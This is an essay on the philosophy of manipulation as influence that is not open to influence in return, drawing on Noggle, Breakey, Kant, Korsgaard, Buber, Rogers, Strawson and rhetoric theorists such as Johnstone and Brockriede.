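# Manipulation as Non-Reciprocal Influence

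## Manipulation, persuasion and the idea of reciprocity

Manipulation is a way of getting people to believe, feel or do something. Most philosophers distinguish it from both coercion and honest argument. It occurs in families, sales, politics and medicine, and people have recently begun to ask whether software and AI systems do it too. Philosophers largely agree about the clear examples but have not agreed on a definition.

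According to one old idea, a manipulator influences the other person but cannot be influenced in return, whereas two people in a real conversation can each change the other's mind. No single thinker held the whole idea, but parts of it go back to Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century and Martin Buber in the twentieth, and others come from theorists of argument, the educator Paulo Freire and the social theorist Jürgen Habermas.

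### Irving and Tonya

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a simple case. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. Noggle doesn't specify X or Y, so suppose Y is taking a job in another city and X is staying where she is.

Irving could coerce Tonya by threatening to send her new employer embarrassing photographs. He could use rational persuasion by pointing out that rents there are twice as high and that the firm has just laid off a third of its staff, then leaving her to think it over. In Noggle's example, he has already tried giving reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use coercion or force. Noggle lists ten other tactics. Irving might charm Tonya so that she wants to please him, make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the drawbacks of the job, or convince her that her friends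 will scorn her for going. He might make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, or let her know that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if she goes. People ordinarily call such tactics manipulation, though Noggle allows that some of them depend on the details. For example, a guilt trip may not count if what Tonya plans is seriously immoral.

Irving, the influencer, is trying to change a belief, feeling or choice of Tonya, the target. Coercion changes the target's options. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom Noggle quotes, describe it as incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect a rational person to resist them. Joseph Raz says that manipulation, by contrast, leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

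McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, takes a more exact definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude when A gets B to adopt it only by giving B reasons, B adopts it through recognising some of those reasons, and A intends all of this. The condition about recognising reasons excludes a case in which Irving's arguments merely prompt Tonya to do her own research, and she stays because of something she found. The conditions all concern A's effect on B, and none requires that B could have changed A's mind.

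Manipulation is harder to define, so the working definition has to be loose. Manipulation is influence that people commonly distinguish from coercion and from rational persuasion, and the competing accounts disagree about the rest. Defining it as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion would include too much. Dressing well for an interview gives the interviewer hardly any evidence of what the candidate is like day to day, so it is not rational persuasion, but Noggle thinks it odd to call it manipulation. That definition may also exclude too much. McKenna describes a philosopher who claims to be setting out the facts without spin but gives a heavily slanted summary of the arguments for and against a favourite view. This philosopher offers reasons, and perhaps even engages in rational persuasion, yet McKenna calls the performance clearly manipulative.

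Usage also varies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, uses "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or behaviour and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. McKenna treats the two as mutually exclusive. The phrase "rational persuasion" avoids most of the confusion.

### What manipulation is and why it is wrong

Noggle splits the subject into two questions. The identification question is how to tell which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is. A second version of his story illustrates the difference. Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who needs to know where. If he plays on her fears to get the location, he plainly manipulates her, but he also seems justified in doing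 so.

The answers to what manipulation is and whether it is wrong still constrain each other. Someone who defines manipulation as all influence besides coercion and rational persuasion, and who also holds that it is wrong whatever the consequences, must conclude that only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. Few people would accept that, since it would make it wrong to wear a suit to impress an interviewer.

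Noggle sorts most existing answers to the identification question into three rough families. In the first, manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. In the second, it is trickery that leads the target into a false belief, an unfitting emotion or some other faulty state of mind. In the third, it is pressure that stops short of coercion, such as Irving's nagging. Noggle also includes hybrids of these and the view that no definition can capture every case.

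The list does not include reciprocity as a separate family, even after the 2026 revision. The closest view appears under the evaluation question, where Noggle discusses the idea that a manipulator treats the target as a device to operate rather than an agent to reason with. Reciprocity's absence is some reason for caution, because philosophers have been proposing definitions of manipulation since the late 1970s and have not generally started from whether the target can answer back.

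### Three parts of the reciprocity criterion

According to the reciprocity criterion, influence is manipulative when the influencer shapes the target but is not open to influence in return. Irving's case shows why this criterion is appealing. Tonya had heard and rejected his reasons before he tried any of the ten tactics. Her refusal changed his method but not his goal, and if guilt does not work, he can try charm next. That description combines three separate ideas: transparency, openness to influence, and a fixed aim.

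Transparency is how far the target can see the influencer's aim, methods and reasons. It can be partial, as when someone is frank about an aim but hides a method. Some theorists equate manipulation with hidden influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also emphasizes transparency. It describes rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals, respecting the target's autonomy and leaving room for reflection, and manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating the target's capacity to reason. A persuader could meet this description of rational persuasion without being at all open to persuasion in return.

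An influencer is open to influence if a good reply from the target could change what the influencer believes or seeks. Laden (2012), in *Reasoning*, requires each person in an exchange to be as open to the others' influence as she hopes they will be to hers. Theorists of argument call an exchange bilateral when both sides can change and unilateral when only one can. Laden's example is Mr Collins's proposal to Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*. Collins lists his reasons for marrying. When Elizabeth refuses, he attributes it to the habits of elegant females, and since he can see no reason for her to refuse, he treats the refusal as mere words. Laden thinks Elizabeth is reasoning and Collins is not, though Collins believes the opposite. For Laden, reasoning with someone means leaving what one says open to her criticism and rejection, and Collins never does this.

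Openness is a disposition, which makes it hard to observe. Two open people can part with their views unchanged because neither heard a good enough argument. *Respectful persuasion is a relay race, not a solo sprint*, published in The Conversation, describes a philosopher's class on the ethics of persuasion in which students try four times to persuade one another, in formats lasting from five minutes to a week. They almost never succeed on politics, but that doesn't mean they were all closed. Relatedly, Laden writes that one finds out whether people are reasoning together by looking at how they go on, and not only at what they have already said.

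A fixed aim is a goal that the influencer will not revise no matter what the target says, though the tactics may change. Nearly every persuader has a definite aim, but a definite aim need not be fixed. McKenna calls persuasion "directional" because to persuade someone is to try to move her attitudes in a particular direction, and the attempt succeeds only if they move that way. If having a direction made influence manipulative, all persuasion would be manipulative. The criterion depends on whether the persuader would give up the goal on hearing a good enough reason to.

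Someone with a fixed aim can still be open to influence in what they believe. Suppose a customer convinces a car salesman that a rival's car is better value. The salesman changes his belief but not his aim, and carries on selling his own cars because that is his job. Anyone applying the reciprocity criterion has to decide whether the belief or the aim counts. For most purposes it is probably the aim, since that is what the customer has to contend with.

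### How the parts come apart

If one leaves the aim aside for a moment, transparency and openness combine in four ways.

| | Open to influence | Closed to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Irving tells Tonya that he wants her to stay, gives his reasons, and would drop the matter if hers were better | Mr Collins lists his reasons for marrying and disregards the refusal |
| Opaque | A surgeon says "90% survival" because it sounds better than "10% fatality", but would withdraw the advice if the patient had a good objection | Anna argues with Bob and keeps back true facts that she expects would turn him against her view |

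In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) gives the example of Anna and Bob, who are discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason for doubt. She doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to take them that way. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it wrongs Bob, because he has not agreed to let her decide which evidence he sees. Breakey thinks the charge would not fit if Anna had no wish to win and left out the same facts only to save time on what she took to be a red herring.

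The surgeon example is Noggle's and comes from the debate over nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that make people more likely to choose one option. His original example doesn't include the surgeon's willingness to withdraw the advice. People disagree about whether a surgeon who uses the framing effect manipulates the patient. If so, a person can manipulate someone while remaining open to a good reply.

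The transparent and closed cell poses a problem for the criterion. Collins belongs there, and Laden complains only that he fails to reason, which is a much weaker charge than manipulation. But Noggle's example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone can belong there too. The parent knows exactly what the teenager wants and how the nagging works, and we can suppose that no argument about the family budget will stop it. People commonly count nagging as manipulation. Collins and the teenager are equally frank and equally unresponsive to reasons, so if only one of them manipulates, something else must explain the difference, and pressure is the obvious candidate.

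Breakey's treatment of advocates supports the same conclusion. Lawyers, politicians and salespeople are known to be obliged to argue one side, and an openly hostile opponent shows by his behaviour that he will do the same. In Breakey's view, none of them commits rational manipulation by leaving out contrary evidence, because listeners have compelling reason to expect the omission and can look for that evidence elsewhere. He does not say that everything they do is therefore permissible. These people may be as closed as Anna, but their audience knows what they are doing, so his account distinguishes them from her by their transparency.

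The parts do tend to occur together, and Breakey gives a reason. Hiding things from people is one way to avoid having to listen to them. When Anna withholds the facts about fetal development, she also protects her own belief from Bob's questions. He cannot press her on evidence he has never seen, and if she has misjudged its importance, she loses the chance to find out. The philosopher in The Conversation describes the reverse, in which a shrewd canvasser manipulates swing voters by pretending to be open to learning from them. This can work because people value reciprocity and tend to return it. The canvasser asks questions and nods at the answers, and the voter becomes less wary because the exchange looks two-way.

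### A strong version and a weak one

The reciprocity criterion can serve as a definition of manipulation or as a more modest claim about it. In the strong version, influencing people while being closed to influence from them is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. This version needs an exception for coercion, since a blackmailer is also closed to argument.

Even with that exception, the strong version conflicts with the usual account of rational persuasion. Suppose Irving convinces Tonya to stay by giving her sound reasons, but nothing she could have said would have changed his mind. He has rationally persuaded her by Mitchell and Douglas's definition, but manipulated her by the strong version. A defender can say that the usual definition is too broad, and that someone who gives reasons but won't listen to any in return is only using them as a tool. That is a serious position,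 but it would count many lectures, sermons and closing speeches as manipulation.

Noggle describes a case that is a problem for this account, though he aims it at a different one. Someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she does not want them. Noggle finds this excessive but not manipulative. The defender has a partial reply, since the person arguing may be closed only to the request to stop and quite ready to hear a counterargument. The defender can make a similar reply about the surgeon, who would listen to an objection but chose words that made one less likely. Openness that the patient never gets to use may not count as openness. The second reply is better, although it reintroduces transparency as a condition of openness.

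The weak version comes in two forms. In one, non-reciprocity is a common sign of manipulation, useful for spotting it but no more decisive than other signs. In the other, it is part of what makes manipulation wrong, however manipulation is defined. This second form has more support. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) criticises Noggle's 1996 definition, which says that a manipulator leads the target away from what the manipulator thinks is ideal for the target. Werner objects that a sufficiently self-centred person could then do almost anything to others without manipulating them, because he sincerely thinks it ideal that they serve him. People who really care about not manipulating others, he argues, must meet several more demanding requirements, including engaging with the other person's reasons in open discussion aimed at mutual understanding. He calls his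 list sketchy and does not offer it as a definition. He also quotes Marcia Baron, who finds a kind of arrogance in manipulative people, who suppose that other people's decisions are theirs to make.

The philosopher writing in The Conversation likewise counts openness to learning as one of three components of respectful persuasion, along with giving reasons and generally not interfering in other people's lives. But persuasion can be disrespectful without being manipulative. In an example borrowed from George Tsai, a stranger in a restaurant overhears a couple and, while one of them is in the restroom, tells the other that she could do better. The stranger is rude, but she may be right and she hides nothing, so it would be a stretch to call her a manipulator.

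## Kant, Buber and Strawson: reasoning with a person or handling one (1785–1962)

People who find out that someone has manipulated them often say that he used them or handled them like an object. Philosophers discussed that complaint long before they tried to define manipulation. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Buber, in *I and Thou* (1923), and the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), each distinguished between dealing with someone as a person and dealing with them as a thing. This distinction only partly supports the reciprocity criterion. A thing cannot talk back, so someone who influences people but will not let them influence him seems to be treating them as things. But one can respect people without being ready to change one's own mind, and Kant, Buber and Strawson differ on whether respect is enough.

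### Kant's false promise

Kant uses the word "things" for beings without reason, and holds that they have only relative worth, as means to something else. He calls rational beings "persons" and holds that their nature marks them out as ends in themselves. From this he derives a command, which philosophers call the formula of humanity, to use humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Humanity here means the capacity to set ends for oneself by reasoning.

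The formula allows people to use one another. In *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (2004, abridged from a 1980 essay), O'Neill gives the example of cashing a check. The customer uses the bank teller to get money, and the teller uses the customer to earn a living. Neither uses the other as a mere means, because both understand the exchange and agree to it.

Kant's example is a man who badly needs a loan. He knows he will never be able to repay it, but he promises to repay by a fixed date because nobody will lend to him otherwise. Kant first objects that if everyone in trouble did this, people would laugh at such promises and nobody could borrow that way. His second objection, under the formula of humanity, is about the lender. The lender cannot possibly agree to the way the borrower is treating him, and so cannot "contain in himself the end" of the borrower's action. Kant hardly explains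 either of these ideas about the lender, and much of the later debate about what it means to use people comes from this passage.

### What the lender cannot agree to

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, takes the word "cannot" literally. People cannot assent to something unless they know what is happening and have some power over it. Coercion takes away the power, and deception takes away the knowledge. The lender thinks he is helping the borrower to have the money for a while, when in fact the borrower will keep it, so the lender never gets to choose the end he is serving. The objection holds even if he likes the borrower so much that he would have given him the money.

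Korsgaard argues that if the lender sees through the false promise and hands over the money anyway, he still has not accepted the promise. If he tells the borrower to drop the nonsense and take the cash, he is making a gift, and if he keeps quiet, he is only pretending to accept. She builds a general test on this. You are treating another person as a mere means if you could not be doing what you are doing if she knew what you were trying to do and had the power to stop you.

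O'Neill's test is very similar. For her, to use someone as a mere means is to involve them in a scheme to which they could not in principle consent. She also applies the test to pressure, arguing that during a famine, what looks like an ordinary sale can be coercive because one party is desperate. Political and commercial bargaining often includes an element of threat, and she admits that it is hard to tell when it becomes coercion. Her test is hard to apply to manipulation for the same reason, because guilt trips and sulking fall between ordinary bargaining and coercion.

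Both tests seem to condemn some innocent behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes some young men lost on a mountain who follow an experienced hiker down, making sure he doesn't notice because they are embarrassed to need him. He cannot choose whether to help them, so on Korsgaard's reading they may be using him merely as a means, which seems much too harsh. One proposed repair counts only choices that the person has a right to make, but then we need a theory of rights before we can say who is using whom. *Never Merely as a Means* reports that several authors have found similar false positives in O'Neill's account.

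The hikers are a bigger problem for a theory of using people than for a theory of manipulation, since they don't change anything the man believes, feels or does. A wife who lies to her husband to keep his birthday party a surprise is a better test. She influences him, and she couldn't surprise him if he knew. Yet he will probably thank her. A Kantian might answer that the husband would happily agree in advance to lies of that kind, but this changes the question from whether he can consent to this lie to whether he would consent to lies like it.

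Korsgaard also makes the broader claim that any attempt to control another person's actions or reactions, except by appealing to her reason, treats her as a mere means. On this view, a liar treats his victim's reason as a machine to be operated, and so, in a small way, does someone who tidies up an anecdote to make sure it gets a laugh. This claim covers more of what people call manipulation than the test of possible assent does. It covers Irving's sulking, for example, because he is not appealing to Tonya's reason, even though she can see what he is doing and can still refuse. But it also covers wearing a suit to a job interview and a good deal of ordinary tact.

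Korsgaard can partly accept that drawback because she thinks Kant was describing an ideal of human relations, and that people need further principles for dealing with those who don't live up to it. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door asking for his victim. Korsgaard replies that a murderer who hides his purpose is already a deceiver trying to use the householder's honesty as a tool, so lying to him is self-defence. She adds that the lie would pass Kant's publicity test, since one could announce in advance that one lies to murderers and still fool this one.

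This permission depends on the murderer's methods, not on how bad his purposes are. Korsgaard accepts the awkward result that you may also lie to a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey so that he can find deserving people to give money to. She thinks it is better to tell him that you know what he is doing, and perhaps that you find it sneaky.

### Buber on imposing and unfolding

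Martin Buber (1878–1965) was a Jewish philosopher, born in Vienna, who taught in Jerusalem from 1938. He started from relationships rather than duties. In *I and Thou*, he describes two ways of relating to whatever one meets. In an I-It relation, a person observes something, classifies it or puts it to use. In an I-Thou relation, the person and the other address each other. This relation is mutual because each acts on the other. For example, Buber writes that pupils form their teachers.

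Buber's I-It relation covers too much to define manipulation. He thinks nobody could live without I-It relations, though someone who had no other kind would not be fully human. Even a friend becomes an It for a moment whenever one notices the colour of his hair.

Buber came much closer to the subject of manipulation in "Elements of the Interhuman", an essay that the journal *Psychiatry* published in English in May 1957. He describes three obstacles to real dialogue. The first is seeming, or caring about the impression one makes. When Peter and Paul talk, each is present as he wants the other to see him, as the other actually sees him and as he sees himself, so Buber counts six ghosts besides the two living men. Another obstacle is that people analyse each other and reduce each other to types, instead of trying to imagine what the other person is wishing and feeling at that moment.

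The last obstacle is imposition. Buber thinks there are two basic ways of affecting another person's views and attitude to life. A person can impose his opinion so that the other takes the result for his own insight. Or he can look in the other person for a disposition towards what he himself has recognised as right, and help it to unfold. Buber's models for these are the propagandist, who imposes, and the educator, who helps the disposition unfold.

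Buber's propagandist wants to influence people but has no interest in them as people. He may study them closely, but only to find qualities he can exploit. Buber regards this kind of propaganda as a refined form of violence, because it pressures people while leaving them with the illusion that they are deciding for themselves. The educator believes that what is right takes a different form in each person, so he cannot want to stamp his own form on a pupil. According to Religion Online's *Education*, Buber's teacher offers values by a raised finger or a subtle hint. Buber did not want the teacher to stand aside altogether, and thought that a pupil has to meet something really different from himself to learn.

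Buber's portrait of the propagandist comes closer to the full idea of non-reciprocal influence than anything else in Kant, Buber or Strawson. The propagandist has a fixed aim, conceals what he is doing, and takes an interest in the other person only for the sake of technique. But the target cannot easily tell a propagandist from an educator, because both, when successful, leave him feeling that he has worked something out for himself, though this is true only with the educator. The difference depends on the influencer's attitude and on whether the disposition being encouraged was already in the person, which an educator could misjudge.

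Buber also says that the propagandist doesn't really believe in his own cause, because he doesn't trust it to succeed without special methods. This seems too simple, since Breakey's Anna sincerely held the view she slanted the evidence for.

### Can therapist and patient meet as equals?

On 18 April 1957, during a three-day conference on his work at the University of Michigan, Buber held a public conversation with the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who ran the counseling center at the University of Chicago. Rogers had developed a method of therapy in which the therapist listens to clients, accepts them and directs them as little as possible. The organisers recorded the conversation and circulated a transcript, *Dialogue between Martin Buber & Carl Rogers*. Anderson and Cissna later used the tape to correct hundreds of errors in earlier versions for *The Martin Buber–Carl Rogers Dialogue*.

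Rogers asked whether his best sessions were examples of what Buber meant by I-Thou. He said that in those moments he was there as a person and not as an examiner. He accepted the client as the client was, and could sense how the experience felt to the client. If the client noticed this, the two really met and both changed, though sometimes the client changed more.

Buber disagreed that Rogers and his client met as equals. Only the client had come for help. Rogers could see the situation from both sides, while the client, being in trouble, could see it only from his own. And both of them looked only at the client's life. Rogers answered that he gave the client's way of seeing things as much authority as his own, and that from inside the relationship it felt like a meeting between equals, however unequal it might look to an observer. Buber replied that he was talking about their actual situation,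 not Rogers's feelings, and that good will could not change it.

Rogers and Buber also disagreed about acceptance. Rogers thought accepting people as they are does more than anything else to help them change. Buber wanted what he called confirmation, which includes the person someone could become, and he said this sometimes meant helping a man against himself. Rogers thought acceptance already included the person's potential. Buber's position carries a risk, because manipulators also tell themselves they are helping people against themselves.

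In *Carl Rogers in Dialogue with Martin Buber*, Cissna and Anderson complain that earlier commentators analysed what the two men said but assumed they were on an equal footing. Rogers and Buber were discussing whether people in unequal positions can meet as equals, and their own positions were slightly unequal because the event was a conference about Buber and he was its guest of honour.

In a postscript to *I and Thou* later that year, Buber extended his argument to teachers and pastors. He wrote that when one person's task is to work on another for a purpose, they can have a real I-Thou relationship, but it cannot be fully mutual. A teacher has to experience the lesson from the pupil's side as well as his own. If the pupil did the same for the teacher, they would become friends rather than teacher and pupil. Blenkinsop (2004), in *Martin Buber's "Education"*, thinks some scholars have overemphasized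 this asymmetry and made the relationship seem static.

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of mutuality. Buber asked whether each person helps the other and can see things from the other's side, which therapist and client plainly don't do equally. Rogers asked whether each can change the other, and in therapy they may well be able to. Openness to influence is much closer to what Rogers had in mind. A therapist might suggest that a client is angry with her father. If she says no, she is frightened of him, and the therapist drops the idea, she has changed his mind about what they were discussing, even though he has never asked her for help or told her about his own father. If he instead treated every denial as further proof of anger, most people would worry about what he was doing to her. One-sided care is therefore not a counterexample to the reciprocity criterion, as long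 as the criterion concerns openness and not equal roles.

### Strawson's two attitudes

Strawson came to the subject through free will. Some philosophers think that if determinism is true, praise, blame and punishment are unjustified, while others think these practices would still have a point. Strawson thought both sides had overlooked ordinary feelings. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt as much whether he was trying to help you or didn't care about you, but you will resent it much more if he didn't care. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, and they respond to the good or ill will other people show us. We take the participant attitude towards someone when we are ready to feel these attitudes towards them.

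The alternative is the objective attitude, in which we see a person as an object of social policy or a subject for treatment, someone to manage, cure or train, or perhaps just to avoid. Strawson says that this attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or the love that two adults feel for each other. It also rules out reasoning with the person. *Rationality and the Reactive Attitudes* (Ross, 2008) quotes Strawson's remark that you can fight someone whom you see wholly objectively, and even negotiate with him, but "you can at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him".

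That describes many manipulators very well, including the canvasser who only pretends to be open to learning from voters.

Strawson thinks the objective attitude is appropriate towards people whom we excuse because they are not fully responsible agents. The Open University's teaching material on his lecture gives a child and an addict as examples. We can also take the attitude towards ordinary adults, to escape the strain of being involved with them, to help with policy or out of curiosity, though Strawson doubts that anyone could keep it up for long. Close adults lose something when they take it towards each other. *Reactivity and Refuge*, a later paper on Strawson, describes the loss as a refusal to let the other person's will give meaning to what he does, and argues that romantic love cannot survive it.

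Therapy and childhood fall between the two attitudes. Strawson says that a psychoanalyst suspends his ordinary reactions to a patient so that people will have less need to suspend them later. Parents move back and forth between the attitudes as their child gradually becomes someone they can reason with. A father who straps a screaming two-year-old into a car seat is handling her, and there is nothing wrong with that, but she could fairly object if he still handled her instead of reasoning with her when she was twenty-five.

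### Respect without a change of mind

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to stop smoking. She gives him the evidence, answers his questions and leaves the decision to him, but nothing he could say would persuade her that smoking is good for him. Kant would not object to this, because the patient knows what she is trying to do and can refuse. Korsgaard quotes a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason* in which Kant describes reason's verdict as the agreement of free citizens, each of whom may voice objections or even a veto. A veto gives the patient a good deal of power over what happens to him, but it does not oblige the doctor to revise her opinion.

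Kant comes closest to requiring openness in his account of respect. In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, he writes that we should suppose there is some truth in other people's errors and look for it, rather than dismiss them as absurd. Mr Collins badly fails to do this with Elizabeth. The doctor could do it by finding out that her patient smokes to cope with night shifts. She may then suggest different help while still wanting him to stop, because Kant requires her to listen but not to be open to changing her aim.

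Korsgaard later went further in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends* (1992), where she describes reciprocity as the sharing of reasons. I have to make your ends and reasons mine, and choose my own so that they can be yours. Someone who lived like that would have to adjust her aims to other people's. But Korsgaard derives this from an ideal of friendship and of acting together, and she distinguishes the reciprocity we owe to everyone from the further kind that friends achieve. Someone can therefore fall short of a friend's standard without being a manipulator.

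Strawson's participant attitude covers quarrelling as well as reasoning, so people can hold it while being completely unwilling to change their minds, as they often are in a quarrel. They cannot, however, be indifferent to each other's good or ill will. The participant attitude doesn't rule out manipulation either. Suppose Irving is really hurt that Tonya wants to leave, and makes her feel guilty about it. He resents her, and he can hope to make her feel guilty only because he sees her as someone who owes him something. On Strawson's account, he is fully involved with her even while he manipulates her.

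Of the three, only Buber requires the influencer to be open to change, and mainly in his account of full dialogue. In a passage from "Elements of the Interhuman" reproduced in Religion Online's *The Life of Dialogue*, he says that nobody can take part in dialogue as a mere observer, or know in advance that he will have nothing to say. Yet in the same essay he allows that I may have to oppose someone's conviction and try to show him, bit by bit, that it is wrong. I must accept him as a partner, but Buber does not add that I must be ready to adopt his conviction. He relaxes mutuality further for teachers, therapists and pastors, but still expects them to keep finding out what their help is like for the person who receives it.

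## Theories of argument that require both sides to be open to persuasion (1955–1982)

Several American scholars who studied argument went further than Buber and asked people to be ready to change their own convictions. In 1955 the philosopher Maurice Natanson complained that scholars of rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking and writing, had never systematically examined the assumptions of their subject. Ten years later he wrote about the risk of arguing. According to Hauser (2007), in *Philosophy and Rhetoric in Dialogue*, Natanson thought that someone who argues in order to persuade may come to see and question something in his own world. For example, a father who tries to talk his son out of leaving medical school might list his reasons and realise that they are mostly about his own disappointed hopes.

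Douglas Ehninger, who wrote textbooks on debate and public speaking, made this risk part of his account of what arguing is. *Douglas Ehninger's Philosophy of Argument* (Golden, 1987) describes a 1970 essay in which Ehninger says that people argue to correct each other's mistakes, and compares argument with correction by compulsion. A manager who orders an employee to stop using a formula in a spreadsheet corrects him unilaterally. He either obeys or doesn't, her attitude is irrelevant, and she risks nothing. If she argues with him instead, they are equal partners and she may succeed only in part. She needs what Ehninger calls "restrained partisanship", an attitude that lets her take a side without trying to win no matter what. He also calls argument "person-risking", because she may discover that the formula was right and that she must change her own mind.

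In terms Ehninger borrowed from Buber, the manager who accepts this risk stops treating the employee as an object to manipulate and starts treating him as a free and responsible person, and she becomes more of a person herself. Ehninger meant this as an ideal. Holm notes in *The Practice of Argumentation in Society* that Ehninger called his account "paradigmatic rather than descriptive". The many stubborn people who argue every day therefore do not refute it, and it cannot show that they are manipulators.

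Ehninger also limits what an arguer has to put at risk. He thought that people can argue only about means, and that the two sides must already share ends and values because argument can't change them. If Irving wants Tonya to stay because he thinks she will be happier, they can argue about whether she will. If he simply wants her company, and she doesn't share that end, Ehninger's method gives her no way to argue with him. His model therefore leaves out the fixed aims that matter most to the reciprocity criterion.

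### Johnstone on one-way and two-way argument

Ehninger drew on the work of Henry W. Johnstone Jr., a philosopher at Pennsylvania State University who co-founded the journal *Philosophy and Rhetoric* in 1968. Johnstone wrote about bilateral argument from the early 1960s until his death in 2000. In Hauser's collection, Stephen Browne sums up the idea with a rule Johnstone published in 1982, that an arguer may use only devices he could in principle allow the other person to use. In unilateral communication, the speaker seeks a result whether or not the other person freely agrees, for example through disguise, threats or authority. A car salesman who invents a rival buyer to hurry a customer along breaks the rule, because he relies on the customer not doing the same to him.

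The rule resembles Korsgaard's test, but Korsgaard asks whether the other person could know what you are doing and stop you, while Johnstone asks whether the other person could do the same to you. On its own, his rule is too lenient. A couple might routinely make each other feel guilty and both regard this as fair. Neither uses a device that they would deny to the other, yet they are still manipulating each other. To explain what is wrong, Johnstone needs his further requirement that arguers respect each other's capacity to judge freely.

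In a 1963 essay, Henry Johnstone wrote that we argue when we want to control what people do or believe but lack the means, or have the means and prefer not to use them (quoted in Goodwin 2001, *Henry Johnstone, Jr.'s Still-Unacknowledged Contributions to Contemporary Argumentation Theory*). In his view, arguing gives the other person the option of resisting, and a procedure that guarantees we will win is not an argument.

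Johnstone wanted arguers to accept both the risk of failing to persuade and the risk of changing their own minds. Only the second involves openness to influence. A street preacher, for example, risks failure with every passer-by but may be in no danger of losing his faith. Johnstone wrote in 1965 that a person willing to run the risks of listening to other people's arguments is open-minded and "to that extent, human".

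None of this requires the two sides to be friendly. Goodwin points out that Johnstone based bilaterality on games, in which each player must allow the other the winning moves he claims for himself, rather than on cooperation. Unlike Ehninger, Johnstone didn't think that people who argue must share any ultimate ends. He thought some of them disagree so deeply that they cannot agree on what counts as a contradiction. Two such people might listen to each other in good faith for years without either changing their mind.

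Johnstone first associated rhetoric with one-way influence and later gave it almost the opposite role. Crosswhite (2001), in *Con Amore*, discusses a 1965 paper in which Johnstone treated rhetoric as a set of techniques for winning assent, which a speaker may hide from the audience. Philosophers may not hide their techniques, he argued, because a conclusion is of no use in philosophy unless people reach it freely. Walton (2001), in *Johnstone's View of Rhetorical and Dialectical Argument*, quotes Johnstone's later admission that his earliest account of rhetoric was "impetuous and unfair". By 1978 Johnstone was describing rhetoric as a wedge that separates people from what they would otherwise accept without thinking. A friend who tells someone to read clause nine before signing a lease is using rhetoric in this sense, while a manipulative landlord would prefer that he sign without stopping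 to read it.

Johnstone extended this idea even to armed robbery. He thought that a robber drives in a wedge because the victim has to consider the threat and could refuse it, although in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred the victim pays up. So the freedom to refuse is not enough to make influence acceptable.

In 1981 Johnstone proposed a principle that does exclude threats. People should always act so as to encourage "the capacity to persuade and to be persuaded", in themselves and in others. Under this principle, Irving should protect both capacities in himself and in Tonya. If he refuses to listen, he suppresses his own capacity to be persuaded. If he sulks until she stops answering, he suppresses her capacity to persuade, and if he makes her doubt her own judgment, he damages both of hers. The principle also handles the guilt-tripping couple better than the rule about devices, because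 each partner makes it harder for the other to speak up.

Crosswhite thinks Johnstone's attempt to build a formal ethics of argument failed, and recommends an ethics of intellectual virtues instead. This has some merit, since a person can obey every rule of discussion with no intention of changing his mind. Johnstone himself wrote in 1973 that people should criticise an argument *con amore*, on behalf of the person who made it, which sounds more like a virtue than a rule.

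### Brockriede's three stances and the feminist reply

Wayne Brockriede, who had written a debate textbook with Ehninger, put the contrast between one-way and two-way argument in sexual terms. *Arguers as Lovers* (Brockriede, 1972) describes three stances that arguers can take towards each other. The rapist uses power to force assent, through threats, commands, rewards and punishments. The seducer uses charm or deceit. He may not feel contempt for the other person, but he is indifferent to her identity and integrity. The lover sees the other as a person and the relationship as bilateral.

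Brockriede counts both force and charm as unilateral, though they feel very different to the target, who may even enjoy the charm. The rapist and the seducer each see the other person as an object or a victim. If she objects, the rapist tries to overcome her resistance and the seducer looks for a better trick, but neither has any reason to reconsider what he wants. The two stances roughly match coercion and deception, and only the seducer is clearly a manipulator. Unilateral argument is therefore a broader category than manipulation. For example, a boss who tells his staff to agree with him or lose their jobs is arguing unilaterally, but he is coercing them rather than manipulating them.

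In 1997 Catherine Palczewski, a feminist scholar of argument, criticised Brockriede for concentrating on whether the arguer intends to manipulate or to have a dialogue. She thought this neglected whether the other person experiences the argument as coercive or as an exchange between equals, and that it implicitly made the arguer a man. Her objection also applies to the reciprocity criterion, because openness to influence is a fact about the influencer. A professor may sincerely want a graduate student to argue back, and might well change his mind if she did, but his openness does her little good if she agrees with everything he says because he will be writing her reference. The target's experience cannot settle the matter alone, though, because someone who has fallen for a skilful seducer may feel that the two of them are talking as equals.

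Other feminists objected to persuasion itself. Sally Miller Gearhart described it in 1979 as a form of violence. In 1995 Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin proposed an alternative called invitational rhetoric, in which a speaker offers her perspective without trying to change the listener's or judging it. A vegetarian might tell her brother why she stopped eating meat and ask him how he sees it, but she would not try to convert him.

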